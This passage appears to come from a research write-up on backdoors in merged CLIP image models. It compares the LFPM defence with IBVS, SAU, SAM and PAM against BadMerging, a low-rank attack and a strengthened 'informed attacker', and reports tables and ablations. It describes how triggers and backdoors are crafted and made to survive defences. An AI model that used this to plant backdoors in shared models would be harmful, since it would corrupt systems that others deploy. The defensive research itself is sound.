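The retest also used a different attack, whose trigger already worked on most images with a clean, unmerged car model. Much of its effect therefore came from a weakness that no contributor had planted, and subtracting an injected backdoor does not necessarily repair that weakness. On ViT-L/14, IBVS raised the ASR from 85.0% to 90.3%.

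### Adding an anti-backdoor vector

Zhu and colleagues ran this retest to compare IBVS with their own defence, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. LFPM trains a new task vector to resist triggers and adds it to the merged model. The defender needs the base model and a set of labelled images, which don't have to come from the merged tasks. Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger, the target class or which source model is malicious.

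The first stage builds a stand-in for the unknown trigger. For each image, the encoder produces a list of 512 features. LFPM looks for 16 directions in this space that contribute little to classifying ordinary images, on the theory that a trigger can act there without disturbing normal behaviour. It then learns a visual prompt, a few extra inputs that enter the network alongside the image. Training adjusts the prompt to do three things:

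- move the merged model's features as far as possible along the 16 directions;
- move them to nearly the same place for every image, since backdoor triggers tend to produce tight clusters;
- leave the remaining features of the base model unchanged, so that the image keeps its meaning.

The second stage fine-tunes a copy of the base model to give the right answer with or without the prompt. Resisting the prompt alone isn't enough, because the developer will mix this model with the backdoored one. LFPM therefore also trains on mixtures of the two models' features,

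(1 − t) · g(x; θ_merged) + t · g(x; θ_anti),

where g is the image encoder, x an image with the prompt, and t the share of the anti-backdoor model. If cross-task linearity holds, these mixed features approximate those of a model with mixed weights, so LFPM doesn't have to build that model at every step. Before each update, it also adjusts the prompt slightly to make the task harder.

The repaired model is

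θ_repaired = θ_pre + (1 − α)τ_merged + ατ_anti,

where τ_merged is the merged model's total change from the base. Zhu and colleagues used α = 0.5 against BadMerging, so the repair halves every skill and backdoor in the merge as well as adding the new vector.

### Results and a better-informed attacker

The table compares LFPM with IBVS and three other defences on the six-task merge. SAU trains on altered images that fool both the suspect model and the model under repair. SAM and PAM train a model to tolerate small changes to its weights, and here they also used the prompts from LFPM's first stage. "Informed attacker" is a version of BadMerging that Zhu and colleagues strengthened with LFPM's principles in mind. "Low-rank attack" is LoBAM, for which the attacker and the defender both fine-tuned with LoRA. All figures are percentages. Accuracy is averaged over the six tasks, and ASR is measured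 on cars.

| Defence | BadMerging: accuracy | BadMerging: ASR | Informed attacker: accuracy | Informed attacker: ASR | Low-rank attack: accuracy | Low-rank attack: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 98.4 | 62.7 | 100 | 58.4 | 86.1 |
| IBVS | 42.9 | 64.2 | 44.0 | 80.1 | 38.8 | 8.6 |
| SAU | 47.0 | 63.0 | 54.9 | 99.2 | 49.2 | 7.3 |
| SAM | 40.6 | 10.0 | 41.1 | 32.3 | 53.7 | 3.2 |
| PAM | 46.7 | 4.4 | 49.1 | 18.1 | 52.2 | 3.1 |
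| LFPM | 58.7 | 0.5 | 57.1 | 2.4 | 54.5 | 3.8 |

Against BadMerging, LFPM was clearly the best of these defences, with the lowest ASR and the highest accuracy. It also worked on models merged by simple averaging, TIES and a related method called DELLA, reducing the ASR from at least 96% to about 1% and accuracy by 3 to 5 points. With low-rank fine-tuning, its advantage almost disappeared, as SAM and PAM had slightly lower ASRs and were only 1 to 2 points less accurate.

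The informed attacker made the trigger's features resemble those of real target-class images, and made the model keep giving the wrong answer when backdoored features were mixed with clean ones. This defeated SAU and weakened PAM, but LFPM remained effective. The result is encouraging but limited, because Zhu and colleagues designed the attack as a general benchmark. An attacker who runs LFPM and optimises a backdoor directly against the repaired model could do better.

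LFPM was less successful at preserving accuracy than at removing the backdoor. On cars, SUN397, satellite images and traffic signs, the merged model averaged 57.1% before the repair and 49.7% after it. Plain CLIP averages 50.3% on these four tasks, so the repair erased the entire accuracy gain from merging. Plain CLIP is probably not a safe alternative, though, because the trigger exploits a weakness that CLIP already has. LFPM preserved accuracy better on other sets of tasks. In one merge, accuracy on house numbers fell only from 79.2% to 71.1%, still far above plain CLIP's 31.5%, and in another, average accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

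Zhu and colleagues tested each part of the method by removing it. Without the training on mixed features and a related adjustment to the gradients, the ASR was 39.9%, compared with 1.1% for the full method in the same experiment. Without the search for 16 special directions, the ASR was only 3.9%, but accuracy was 3.5 points lower. Teaching a model to resist the stand-in trigger is therefore not enough by itself, and the training also has to take the backdoored model into account.

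The theory behind the mixing only partly fits the experiments. During training, the squared distance between the anti-backdoor model and the merged one grew from 0.33 to 6.85, while curvature fell from 5.47 to 0.22. The product of the two, which limits the deviation from linearity, stayed roughly constant. But when Zhu and colleagues checked the features directly, cross-task linearity held only for α between 0.6 and 1. Training used values of t from 0.9 to 1. In the experiments, the repair worked at α = 0.5, which is outside both ranges, so the theory doesn't guarantee that result.

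LFPM took about 19 minutes on their hardware. IBVS took 3.7 hours, mostly because it has to fine-tune two models.

### Effects on other tasks

A trigger aimed at cars may also change predictions on the other five tasks. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of predictions it changed, which averaged 55.6% across those tasks for the separate source models. Merging raised the average to 69.6%, and LFPM lowered it to 9.9%. In another set of tasks, where the trigger targeted CIFAR-10, the share was 32.3% for separate models, 88.1% after merging and 4.8% after LFPM.

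Zhu and colleagues interpret the rise as a backdoor leaking from one task to others through the merge. As with the SVHN results, part of the rise may come from merging itself, which weakens each skill. Merging only clean models would show how much. The fall after LFPM is easier to interpret. The repaired model is even worse at most tasks, yet the trigger changes far fewer of its predictions, so the repair must have made it less sensitive to the trigger. LFPM is therefore also unlikely to have merely shifted the trigger's effect to other classes, at least on these tasks. For cars, the study reports only the ASR.

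One comparison on ViT-L/14 gives better evidence that merging can create a vulnerability. The trigger succeeded on 0.4% of images with the separate car model and on 85.0% after merging. LFPM reduced this to 0.9%. However, the merged model was poor even before the repair, with 61.1% accuracy on cars compared with 77.8% for plain ViT-L/14. A developer would probably have rejected that model or chosen a different λ, and a merge that kept more of the clean car vector might have been less vulnerable to the trigger.
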